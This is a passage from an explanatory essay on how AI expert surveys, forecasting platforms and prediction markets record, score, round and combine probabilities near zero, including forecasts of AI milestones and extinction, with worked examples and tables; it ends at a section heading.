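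Another Wave 8 question separates "never" from "not soon", which ESPAI's fixed-probabilities framing does not. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all human professionals at most non-physical work. Panelists then said when this agreement would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Someone who gave these answers would put the chance of agreement by 2039 at 80% × 25%, or 20%. A sceptic could give a 3% chance of agreement before 2100 and still name a plausible year for it, without having to write "never".

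A third format caused a misunderstanding. In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. It reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

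The difference matters most for small numbers. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 2% chance and expects 70% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. The correct answer to the question is then 2% × 70% + 98% × 3%, or about 4.3%, more than twice the panelist's probability. A panelist who considers rapid progress impossible should still answer 3%, so disagreement among the voters sets a floor on sensible answers.

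### What each instrument records below 1%

The XPT provides the most detail below 1%. Its forecasters gave a probability for each date, could answer one in a million or less, and had months to consider whether they meant 0.1% or 0.01%. But there are no outcomes to check these forecasts against, so it is hard to know how much of that detail reflects knowledge.

In ESPAI's fixed-years and extinction questions, respondents type numbers into text boxes, so they can enter values below 1%. But someone answering many questions in 15 minutes may think only of whole numbers. Grace says it wouldn't surprise her if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a per cent, but that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean. She is right about both. If the 25% of respondents who answered 0% in 2022 had all meant 0.1%, the mean would have risen by only 0.025 percentage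 points. However, the answers don't show how small the sceptics' probabilities are.

LEAP falls in between. Its panelists have more practice, and the Wave 8 question on AGI asks directly for the chance that the event will happen at all. But the published summary gives only the years by which the conditional probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. To find the chance of agreement by 2028, a reader would have to extend a curve well below the 25% point, and the result would depend on the curve's shape, as with ESPAI's gamma fits.

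### Who is missing from the lower tail

Sceptics like the superforecasters who turned down the XPT may also be missing from ESPAI. If people who would answer 0% were half as likely to respond as everyone else, the 25% of zeros in the 2022 results would correspond to 40% among all the researchers invited, and the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome would fall from 14% to about 11%.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that such a bias explains the 5% median. The invitations did not mention risk. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part because of strong fears about AI.

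These are good arguments about the median, but they leave the share of zeros uncertain. Some people may decline because the whole subject seems silly to them, and they would be missing from every group of respondents, including respondents who have thought little about AI. Completion was also lower in 2022, the year of the 25% figure, when 73% of respondents finished. Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents in 2023 and found that industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were less likely to take part. They could compare only public information such as gender and citations, not the probabilities that non-respondents would have given.

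In a small group, a few missing people can noticeably change a median near zero. After the XPT, the institute sent participants a further survey, which 78 of the 88 superforecasters answered. The median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all 88 and 0.225% among those 78. Leaving out ten people lowered the median by about 40% without any change in individual forecasts. Among the AI experts, the median fell from 3% to 2% when the group shrank from 29 to 21.

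LEAP can avoid this problem when measuring changes over time by comparing the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute did so with the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, and found that both groups had come to expect a larger impact from AI. But the comparison leaves out people who dropped out or never joined.

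## How do forecasting platforms and prediction markets handle probabilities near zero?

ESPAI respondents can type any number into a text box, but most forecasting platforms and prediction markets refuse probabilities below a minimum, or floor. Forecasts above the floor can also stay too high, because the points or money these sites offer often give people little reason to lower them.

### The lowest number a user can enter

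Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. On its Baseline scale, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Because of the probability limits, the worst possible score is −897 instead of minus infinity.

For questions that ask for a date, Metaculus sets a different kind of floor by adding about 1% probability in total, spread evenly across the whole range of dates. If the range covers a century, the forecast of someone who is certain that an AI milestone is more than ten years away still gives those ten years about 0.1%.

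Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, appears to set no minimum probability. One user complains in the essay *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* that the best performers on a single question are usually overconfident people who entered 0% or 100% on the first day and got lucky. The site can accept zeros because it uses a version of the Brier score, under which the penalty for any forecast is finite.

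In a prediction market, the lowest price at which people can trade sets the floor for probabilities. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 2 cents corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Kalshi, a US exchange for such contracts, once priced all of them in steps of 1 cent. Kalshi's *Subpenny pricing*, an early notice to programmers, announced finer steps to make prices near 0% and 100% more accurate.

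By November 2026, the lowest possible price on Kalshi depended on the market. Kalshi's *Fixed point migration* lists price grids whose smallest steps range from 1 cent to a hundredth of a cent. Most grids with finer steps at the ends of the price range use them only below 10 cents and above 90 cents, where "small absolute price differences represent large relative changes in implied probability". Contracts that combine several events can trade in steps of a hundredth of a cent below 1 cent. Kalshi does not allow a price of exactly 0 and rejects attempts to change an order to that price. A price of 1 cent may therefore be the lowest possible on one Kalshi market and a hundred times the lowest possible on another.

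Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, had a similar system in 2025. Prices usually moved in steps of 1 cent, but the step shrank to a tenth of a cent when the price fell below 4 cents or rose above 96 cents. Manifold, where people trade play money, has traditionally kept ordinary yes-or-no markets between 1% and 99%.

### What a floor does to smaller probabilities

Someone who shared the XPT superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030 could not enter that forecast on Metaculus. They would have to skip the question or enter 0.1%, which is a thousand times higher. If they entered 0.1%, later readers could not tell them apart from someone who believed 0.1%.

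The 0.1% floor barely lowers a forecaster's score, but it affects later checks of calibration. If half the people who enter 0.1% believe it and the other half believe one in a million, the events will happen only about half as often as the entries imply, even if all the forecasters are well calibrated. They will look too cautious because the platform didn't let them enter a lower number.

Floors can distort forecasts more when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a market asks which company will have the best AI model at the end of the year, and 20 of the companies listed have a true chance of 0.1% each, or 2% together. If each has its own contract and the lowest price is 1 cent, the 20 prices would add up to at least 20 cents, implying a combined chance of at least 20%.

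A contract like this may not trade at all. People may offer to sell at 1 cent while nobody is willing to buy, and the last recorded price could be weeks old. The "1%" on the screen then means only that nobody would pay 1 cent.

### Why sellers leave small prices alone

Prices can also stay too high when they are well above the floor. Suppose a trader considers an event impossible, and a contract on it costs 2 cents and resolves in three years. She can sell the contract for 2 cents, but she has to deposit the other 98 cents of the possible $1 payout. If she is right, she gets the deposit back after three years and keeps the 2 cents, which is a total return of 2.04%, or about 0.7% a year before fees. She would earn more from a savings account that pays 4% a year.

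We can work out the lowest price at which selling makes sense. Let p be the event's true probability, r the yearly return that the trader could get elsewhere, and T the number of years until the contract resolves. The seller's side of the contract pays $1 with probability 1 − p, so it is worth (1 − p)/(1 + r)ᵀ dollars today. She should sell only if the contract's price is at least

1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)ᵀ

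With r at 4%, T at three years and p at 0, this comes to 11 cents, so even a trader who is certain the event won't happen would want that much before selling.

Buyers face a much smaller cost because they put up only the price of the contract. If the true probability is 1%, a buyer who cares only about money should pay at most p/(1 + r)ᵀ, or about 0.9 cents. A seller with the same belief wants at least 12 cents. If the price is between these two values, well-informed traders who plan to hold the contract until it resolves have no reason to correct it.

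This gap also lets a few enthusiasts cheaply keep a price from falling. Buying 10,000 contracts at 2 cents costs them $200, but traders betting against them have to deposit $9,800.

However, traders don't have to wait for the event. Interactive Brokers tells customers that they can close a position early by buying the opposite side of the contract, after which the exchange cancels both sides and pays out the fixed amount. If a trader sells at 2 cents and the price drops to 1 cent a month later, she earns about 1% in a month, an excellent return. But she needs other traders to lower the price soon, and they have the same reasons not to trade as she does. News that rules out the event, or an approaching deadline, can solve this problem by shortening the wait.

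### What interest changes

An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions. The brokerage Interactive Brokers offers contracts from the exchange ForecastEx that pay 3.14% a year on a position's market value. A seller who could earn 4% elsewhere then gives up less than one percentage point a year.

The table shows the lowest price a seller should accept for an event with a true probability of 1%, if she can earn 4% elsewhere and holds the contract until it resolves. The last column assumes she reinvests the interest at the same rate.

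| Time until resolution | No interest | 3.14% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 3 years | 12.0 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 5 years | 18.6 cents | 5.0 cents |

Interest makes a large difference, but the price of a five-year contract can still stay at five times the event's true probability. The price also depends on the gap between the exchange's interest rate and rates elsewhere. If rates elsewhere rise and the exchange doesn't raise its own, sellers will want higher prices even though the event has not become more likely.

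Users of play-money sites can't put their balance in a savings account, but it is limited, and they can still spend it on questions that resolve sooner. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that ranking people by profit discourages them from forecasting long-term questions. Lending them money can help, but the ranking then depends heavily on the loan's percentage return.

### Longshot bias

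Tied-up capital explains why sellers don't correct a high price, but not why buyers pay it. Researchers first studied this kind of overpaying at racetracks, where bettors lose a larger share of their stakes on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern called longshot bias. Some bettors may overestimate small chances, while others may enjoy making a small bet that could win a large prize.

Researchers measure the bias in a prediction market by comparing the price of contracts with how often they pay out. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. If 5% of such contracts pay out, buyers break even before fees. If only 2% pay out, buyers spend $5 on every 100 contracts and get back $2, a loss of 60%.

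Losses on Kalshi have been about this large. In *Makers and Takers* (2025), the economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan analysed more than 300,000 contract prices and found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Many Kalshi contracts resolve within days or weeks, so the cost of waiting can explain only a small part of the loss.

The minimum price may explain another part of buyers' losses. If an event has a 0.4% chance and the lowest price for a contract that pays $1 is 1 cent, anyone who buys at that price will lose 60% on average, even if they know the true probability and only want a chance at the payout. Finer price steps should reduce these losses, but they won't help if buyers still overestimate small chances.

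This result is an average for contracts on subjects such as sport and the weather, and it may not apply to AI, where traders have much less experience of similar events. Longshot bias also describes a whole group of contracts, some of which may be underpriced. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the price of every cheap AI contract by 2.5.

### When the reward is points

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open don't ask for deposits, so tied-up capital can't distort their forecasts. But their users have limited time, and the scoring system affects which questions they answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a person who wants a good average score should sometimes skip a question even if they know the exact probability.

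When a forecaster's record is a plain average of Brier scores, answering easy questions about things that almost certainly won't happen is a good way to improve it. Someone with an average of 0.09 can expect to improve it only on questions with a true probability below 10% or above 90%, because even a perfectly informed forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

The incentive reverses if the site averages each person's lead over the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives an AI milestone 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. If she enters 0%, she beats the crowd's Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. (Sempere and Lawsen use a formula that gives half as much.) Good forecasters typically beat the crowd by at least 0.05 per question, so her correct answer would lower her average. She would do better by skipping this question and looking for one on which the crowd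 is badly wrong. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes the penalty, but the reward for correcting the 5% is still tiny.

Copying the crowd is another way to earn points with little effort. Either Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was then a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. Metaculus has since changed its scoring, but copying should still earn points on average, because the community forecast is usually better than most of the individual forecasts it combines. To discourage copying, the site hides the community forecast when a question opens. If many people copy a forecast of 1% and then forget about it, a few better-informed people will have trouble moving the community forecast to 0.1%.

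Long deadlines can also push forecasts upwards. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading user of CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site focused on technology and security, on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He said that a Yes would earn many points, while a No would probably take five years to arrive, by which time he wouldn't care about his score. An impatient forecaster has the same reason to enter too high a probability for any AI milestone with a distant deadline, because only a Yes is likely to come early.

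### Questions that nobody can win

Questions about human extinction reverse this incentive. Forecasters have joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest probability the site allows, because it earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody would be left to care about the score otherwise.

The logic is sound for someone who cares only about points, and the temptation is greatest for the people who are most worried. These are the Baseline scores on Metaculus if humanity survives:

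| Probability of extinction entered | Score if humanity survives |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 |
| 1% | 98.6 |
| 20% | 67.8 |

If a question asks about human extinction and it doesn't happen, a forecaster who believed the probability was 1% gains only 1.3 points by having entered 0.1% instead, but one who believed it was 20% gains 32. Scoring rules normally prevent this kind of understatement with a huge penalty if the event happens, but after extinction no forecaster would be left to receive it.

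For a question that resolves in 2100, the points are too distant to matter much. One forecaster roughly guessed a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that such a user will still care about the points. Together these give a chance of about one in 10,000, which makes the 32 points worth about 0.003 points today. Even a slight preference for honesty should outweigh that. Careful work also goes unrewarded, so people have little reason to spend an afternoon deciding between 0.1% and 1%. This is probably the more serious problem.

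The problem is worse in markets that use real money, because the buyer of an extinction contract can never collect. However likely extinction is, the contract is worth nothing to anyone who plans to hold it to the end. The seller gets paid in every future in which anyone can be paid, so her lowest price doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. It is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵀ, where r is the annual interest rate and T is the number of years. At 4% interest over three years, this is 11 cents whether she thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in three. People might still buy the contract to resell it or to make a point, but the price would be poor evidence of the risk.

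Smaller catastrophes cause a milder form of the same problem. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, most winning traders would survive, but they might reasonably doubt that the exchange could still pay them.

### Reading near-zero forecasts about AI

The best-known extinction forecast on Metaculus comes from jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). In January 2025, the community forecast from 1,285 forecasters was 1%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 8%. By October 2025 about 1,800 people had taken part, and the forecast was still 1%.

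The bottom of that range is at the site's floor, so roughly a quarter of the forecasts, after Metaculus gives more weight to recent ones, must have been as low as the site allows. Some of these forecasters may have believed 0.1% and others one in a million, and some may have been joking. The 1% median is well above the floor, so allowing lower entries wouldn't have changed it unless people who had skipped the question joined in. But the median may be out of date. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it. This question is due to stay open for 82 years, so a forecast can stand for about eight years without its author looking at it again.

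Forecasters have more reason to care about their points when a question has an earlier deadline. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is scheduled to resolve in January 2036, when most of today's forecasters should still be alive to benefit from a good score. If many of them were entering the lowest number to win points, the forecasts should cluster near 0.1%.

Early forecasts on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1.0% among 70 forecasters, but a mean of 13.2%. For the mean to be that high, the upper half of the forecasts must have averaged at least 25%. Many forecasters were clearly willing to lose points if humanity survived, but we can't tell how many of the low forecasts were sincere. By October 2025, the question had 142 forecasters and a median of 2%.

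The page for that question also listed a 2% forecast that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100, which is higher than the 1% forecast for extinction from any cause by the same date. The questions have different thresholds, since a population of 4,000 would count for the AI question but not for the extinction question. The two forecasts are also medians from different crowds, and only 76 people had answered the AI question, so perhaps no forecaster holds both views.

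A low market price for an ordinary AI milestone is better evidence that the milestone is unlikely than that its probability is as high as the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a milestone happens within a year costs 3 cents, and the exchange pays no interest. If savings accounts pay 4%, a trader who is certain that the milestone won't happen would want at least 3.8 cents to sell. The price could therefore stay at 3 cents even if every well-informed trader thought the true chance was 0. But if those traders thought the chance was 10%, the contract would be worth more than 9 cents to them, and their buying would raise the price. For extinction, a low price is not good evidence of either, because people who expect the event have no reason to buy.

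## What happens to small probabilities when they are rounded and combined?

Metaculus showed a 1% probability of human extinction, which summarized forecasts from about 1,800 people. Many of them had probably rounded their estimates before entering them, and the site then combined the entries into one number. Either step can change a small probability by a factor of ten.

### Heaping

When people state probabilities, they tend to give a few round numbers, such as 0, 5, 10 and 50%, a pattern statisticians call heaping. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, measured it in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Each round of the survey had 22 to 38 questions about the chance of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. In any one round, only 13–18% of respondents gave any answer that wasn't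 a multiple of 5. On the chance of an economic depression within ten years, 23% of the answers were exactly 50%, which some researchers think people use to mean "I have no idea".

About half of the respondents rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. Even so, their small probabilities were fairly coarse. Answers were least rounded on the question of whether medical bills would exceed $8,000 in the next year, and even there only 7% were numbers like 1% or 3%. AI researchers may round less than this, since Giustinelli and colleagues found less rounding among people with more education.

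One suggestion is to treat each answer as a range, inferred from the person's other answers. Someone who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85% to four questions about personal finances appears to round to the nearest 5 near the ends of the scale and to the nearest 10 in the middle. If the same person answers 0 to another question, their actual belief could be anything up to 2.5%. For someone who rounds everything to the nearest 10, a 0 could mean anything up to 5%, which covers the whole range of near-zero forecasts.

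Heaping can also keep a median from changing. If a third of respondents answer exactly 5% and the median falls among them, many people can change their answers without moving it. This may be one reason ESPAI's median for an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% in three surveys while the mean changed.

### How much accuracy rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how rounding affects good forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions from the geopolitical tournaments in which Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters. These forecasters also favored round numbers. About half of their forecasts were multiples of 10, another quarter were multiples of 5, and 19% were exactly 0 or 100%.

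The researchers divided the probability scale into two, three or seven bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. They chose the bins to match the language of intelligence reports. The two-bin version corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The three-bin version corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-bin version to phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much the average Brier score rose, with higher scores meaning less accurate forecasts.

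| Bins | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal bins | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| 3 equal bins | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 7 bins, narrower at the ends | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

A few questions pull these averages up. With seven equal bins, the superforecasters' score rose by 10% on the median question, compared with 40% on average. The percentage increases are also large because the superforecasters' scores were already so good. The lowest of the seven bins covers 0 to 14%, with a midpoint of about 7%. If a superforecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding the 1% to 7% raises the score to 0.005, which is about 50 times as high but still good.

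The last row of the table uses the 2015 US intelligence guidelines, whose lowest bin ends at 5%. This change alone removed most of the superforecasters' loss, so most of the loss from equal bins must have come from the ends of the scale. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that when scales have too few categories, "it is the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters whose beliefs are being discarded".

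For forecasters as a whole, rounding all forecasts below 14% to about 7% did little harm. It made the average Brier score 3.4% worse, but slightly improved the score on the median question and improved log scores. Many of their lowest forecasts were evidently too low. After adjusting for overall accuracy, the researchers found that an hour of training in probability, working in a team and answering more questions each predicted who could make finer distinctions, but education and numeracy did not.

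The study gives little evidence about probabilities below 1%, because Friedman and colleagues changed every 0% to 1% to avoid infinite penalties under the log score. People also made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. The study therefore doesn't show that a superforecaster can tell 0.1% from 1% on a question about AI in 2040.

### Measuring precision in log odds

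Measured in odds, bins of equal width in percentage points are far coarser near zero than in the middle of the scale. Forecasts of 0.0001% and 4% both fall in a bin from 0 to 5%, although their odds differ by a factor of about 42,000. The odds of 51% and 54%, which share a bin from 50% to 55%, differ by only 13%.

Some forecasters propose measuring precision in log odds, often in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. They take a set of resolved forecasts, add a little random noise to the log odds of each, convert the results back to probabilities and score them. Then they increase the noise until the scores clearly get worse. If half a bit of noise doesn't clearly worsen the scores, finer distinctions in the forecasts contained no useful information. Rounding the log odds is simpler, but in a small data set it can improve the scores by luck, for example by moving 75% to 77% for an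 event that happened.

Bins of equal width in log odds have the opposite weakness, because they are too wide near 50%. If seven of them cover the range from 0.01% to 99.99%, the lowest three run from 0.01% to 0.14%, from 0.14% to 1.9% and from 1.9% to 21%. Those are sensible bins for unlikely AI milestones, but the middle bin runs from 21% to 79%, which is too wide to be useful for a close election. People's precision may also vary along the scale. Someone who can reliably distinguish 40% from 50% may have no idea whether an event's probability is 0.1% or 0.15%, even though the two steps are about equally long in log odds.

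### Four ways to combine forecasts

Suppose five people give an AI milestone probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. There are several ways to turn these into one number:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.
- The median is the middle forecast when they are in order of size.
- The geometric mean of odds is (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where each o is a person's odds, p/(1 − p). The result, o, converts back to a probability of o/(1 + o).
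- Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power d that is greater than 1.

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the log odds. Here the log odds are −9.21, −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85, and their average is −4.90. This corresponds to odds of 0.0074 and a probability of 0.74%.

Extremizing multiplies the average log odds by d, so the result depends on the choice of d. Hickman and Jacobs (2023), in *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*, a software package from the Forecasting Research Institute, include a formula by the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that depends only on the number of forecasters:

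d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

For five people d is 1.53, and for large groups it approaches 1.73.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.2% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (d = 1.53) | 0.056% |

All four methods use the same five forecasts, but the highest result is about 130 times the lowest. If the forecasts had all been between 40% and 60%, the choice of method would hardly have mattered.

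### When someone answers 0

If the lowest forecaster answers 0 instead of 0.01%, the mean is still 7.2% and the median is still 1%. But the geometric mean of odds now gives a combined forecast of 0, whatever the other four people think, because it multiplies the odds together and one of them is 0.

Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, and the combined forecast depends heavily on which number they choose. Raising the zero to 0.1% gives a combined forecast of 1.2%, while raising it to only 0.0001% gives 0.30%.

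Hickman and Jacobs's package replaces zeros with the 5th percentile of the nonzero forecasts. In this example, the usual percentile calculation gives 0.235%, and the combined forecast is 1.4%. The combined forecast was 0.74% when the same person answered 0.01%, so by becoming more sceptical and answering 0, that person would have nearly doubled the group's forecast. The replacement is also higher than the 0.1% that another member of the group entered, which can't be what the person who answered 0 meant.

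A larger group doesn't solve the problem if it also has more zeros. In ESPAI's 2022 survey, 25% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 0. Replacing those zeros with 0.1% instead of 0.0001% would multiply the combined odds by about 1,000^0.25, or 5.6. Some respondents enter 0 to mean "impossible" and others to mean "well below 1%", so no single replacement is right for all of them. A platform with a minimum probability, such as Metaculus, keeps zeros out of the geometric mean only by replacing them in advance. Anyone who publishes a geometric mean from data with many zeros should state the replacement value and show how the result changes with a different one.

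### The case for each method

The arithmetic mean is correct when the forecasts come from rival models and exactly one of them is right. If each of the five models is equally likely to be the right one, the law of total probability gives the milestone a probability of 7.2%. The mean also keeps forecasts consistent. If each forecaster's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, the means will too.

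The mean's main drawback near zero is that changes in low forecasts barely affect it. The 30% forecast contributes six of the 7.2 percentage points. If the other four people changed their forecasts to one in a billion, the mean would only fall to about 6%.

The median protects against typing errors, jokes and zeros because it depends only on the middle of the group. In the example, the two highest forecasters could both move to 99% without changing it. But if the middle forecaster moved from 1% to 4%, the median would quadruple.

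Medians can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three forecasters predict which of three companies will reach a milestone first, and each gives a different company 90% and the other two 5% each. The median for every company is 5%, so the medians add up to 15% even though one company must win. Metaculus warns that the combined forecasts in its question groups, which put related questions on one page, need not add up to 100%. A near-zero median for one option in such a group may therefore reflect disagreement about which option will happen.

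The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 1% to 0.1% as about equal to the step from 10% to 1%, as Bayes' rule does. It also has a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose all five forecasters agree that some news makes the odds ten times as high. With the geometric mean of odds, they get 6.9% whether they update their own forecasts and then combine them, or combine first and update the result. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 25% and combining first gives 44%.

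Defenders of the mean reply that the news should also change how much we trust each forecaster. The one who said 30% had given the news a higher probability than the others had, so she deserves more weight after it arrives. If we adjust the weights by Bayes' rule, the mean gives 44% whether we average before or after updating on the news. The geometric mean is consistent only if we keep the weights equal, and so ignore the news as evidence about the forecasters.

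The choice of how to combine forecasts is also connected to the scoring rule. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and we don't know whom to trust. Picking one at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Using the arithmetic mean, 30%, improves the score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. Under the log score, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is 25%, the geometric mean of odds. Someone who prefers the log score because it separates 1% from 0.01% therefore also has a reason to combine forecasts using the geometric mean of odds.

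The argument for extremizing is that forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose five people all start at 10%, and each learns something independent that halves the odds. Each person's forecast is now 5.3%, and so is any average of the five. But someone who knew all five facts would halve the odds five times and arrive at 0.35%. If all five people had instead learned the same fact from the same article, 5.3% would be right, and extremizing would count that fact more than once. People who forecast AI read many of the same papers and often see each other's forecasts, which makes extremizing their forecasts riskier.

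Extremizing also uses 50% as its starting point, so it lowers every forecast below 50%. If milestones of a certain kind usually happen 2% of the time and a group says 4%, the group's evidence suggests that this milestone is more likely than usual, but extremizing would wrongly lower the forecast. One alternative is to push the forecast away from the historical rate. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla hesitantly recommends this where the historical rate has been fairly constant, but there may be no such rate for AI milestones.

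### Which method has been most accurate?

In a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that the geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the mean or the median. An extremized version, which raises that mean to a power greater than one, did best. Critics point out that the researchers chose the power after they knew the outcomes. But Tetlock's team also won its tournament with a method that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and extremized the result.

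A forecaster who compared the methods on 847 resolved Metaculus questions got similar results:

| Method | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores about twice as much as replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds. The comparison used whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it included no zeros or other forecasts below 1%. With such forecasts, the geometric mean may have a larger advantage, because it reflects very low probabilities more strongly, or no advantage, because a few careless forecasts can make it far too low.

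The results for extremizing were mixed. Raising the odds to the power 2.5 made the log score worse, while a power of 1.5 gave the best results in a later test. Metaculus forecasts had been too close to 50% before 2020 but were much better calibrated afterwards, so a power that suits the old questions may be too strong for new ones. Near zero, an error in the power can change the combined forecast by a large factor. In the example with five forecasts, a power of 1.5 gives 0.064% and 2.5 gives 0.0005%. Sevilla recommends extremizing but writes that he does not "see the question as settled".

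### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus combines forecasts with a recency-weighted median. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. The combined forecast is the value with half of the total weight on either side.

The weighted median can therefore depend heavily on the order in which people forecast. Suppose the oldest of our five forecasts has a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on up to 5 for the newest. (Metaculus uses a different formula.) The weighted median is 0.1% if the forecasts fell over time from 30% to 0.01%, and 5% if they rose from 0.01% to 30%.

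Favoring recent forecasts is often an advantage. When a question has a deadline, the probability usually falls as time passes without the event, so older forecasts become too high. But if a dramatic news story attracts many new forecasters who know less than the earlier ones, the combined forecast will shift toward their estimates.

*Kairosis* (2024) proposes setting the weights by looking for changes in opinion. For each past moment, the method compares how forecasts before and after it are distributed among bins, and estimates the probability that opinion last shifted then. Forecasts made since a likely shift get more weight, and the result is again a weighted median. Wide bins can hide changes near zero. If the bins were ten percentage points wide, the method would miss a crowd's move from 5% to 0.1%, because both values fall in the same bin.

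Metaculus used to publish a second combined forecast, which it retired in November 2024. According to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, this forecast gave more weight to people with good records and extremized the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. Based on these scores, Metaculus probably lost little overall accuracy by retiring it, but the scores would be almost the same even if one forecast had been much better at telling 1% from 0.1%.

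### When should a few high estimates count?

Whether the person who said 30% should move the group's forecast depends on why she said it. If she works at an AI company and has seen unpublished results, her forecast deserves more weight than the others. The median would barely reflect it, and the mean would give it only a fifth of the weight. Better still, she could explain her reasons, if she is able to share them, so that the other four can revise their forecasts before anyone combines them.

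She may instead have thought of a way for the milestone to happen that the others overlooked. In that case the forecasters have different models of the problem, and the mean is a reasonable choice if nobody can tell which model is right. The choice between mean and median matters most for catastrophes. If a government thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, the expected harm is proportional to the mean, and the 30% forecast accounts for 83% of it. If the government used the median, its estimate of the expected harm would be about one-seventh as large.

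A high estimate should not count if it comes from a mistake. The respondent may have typed 30 when they meant 0.3, misread the question, or turned the word "unlikely" into a number without thinking. Analysts can sometimes find such errors by asking people to confirm surprising answers. When they can't ask, as in an anonymous survey, the median is safer.

Low estimates need the same scrutiny if the analyst uses the geometric mean of odds. If the person who said 0.01% had typed one in a billion instead, the combined forecast would have fallen from 0.74% to 0.074%. Someone who makes up a very small number to express strong disbelief can therefore influence the result more than someone who thought carefully about whether they meant 1% or 5%.

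## How accurate are forecasts below five per cent in general?

How much weight a group's lowest forecasts deserve depends partly on how accurate such forecasts usually are. Research outside AI has produced two findings that seem opposed but can both be true of the same people. In experiments, people often overestimate rare dangers, but events that forecasters call nearly impossible happen more often than the forecasters expect.

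### Weighting a small chance and believing in it

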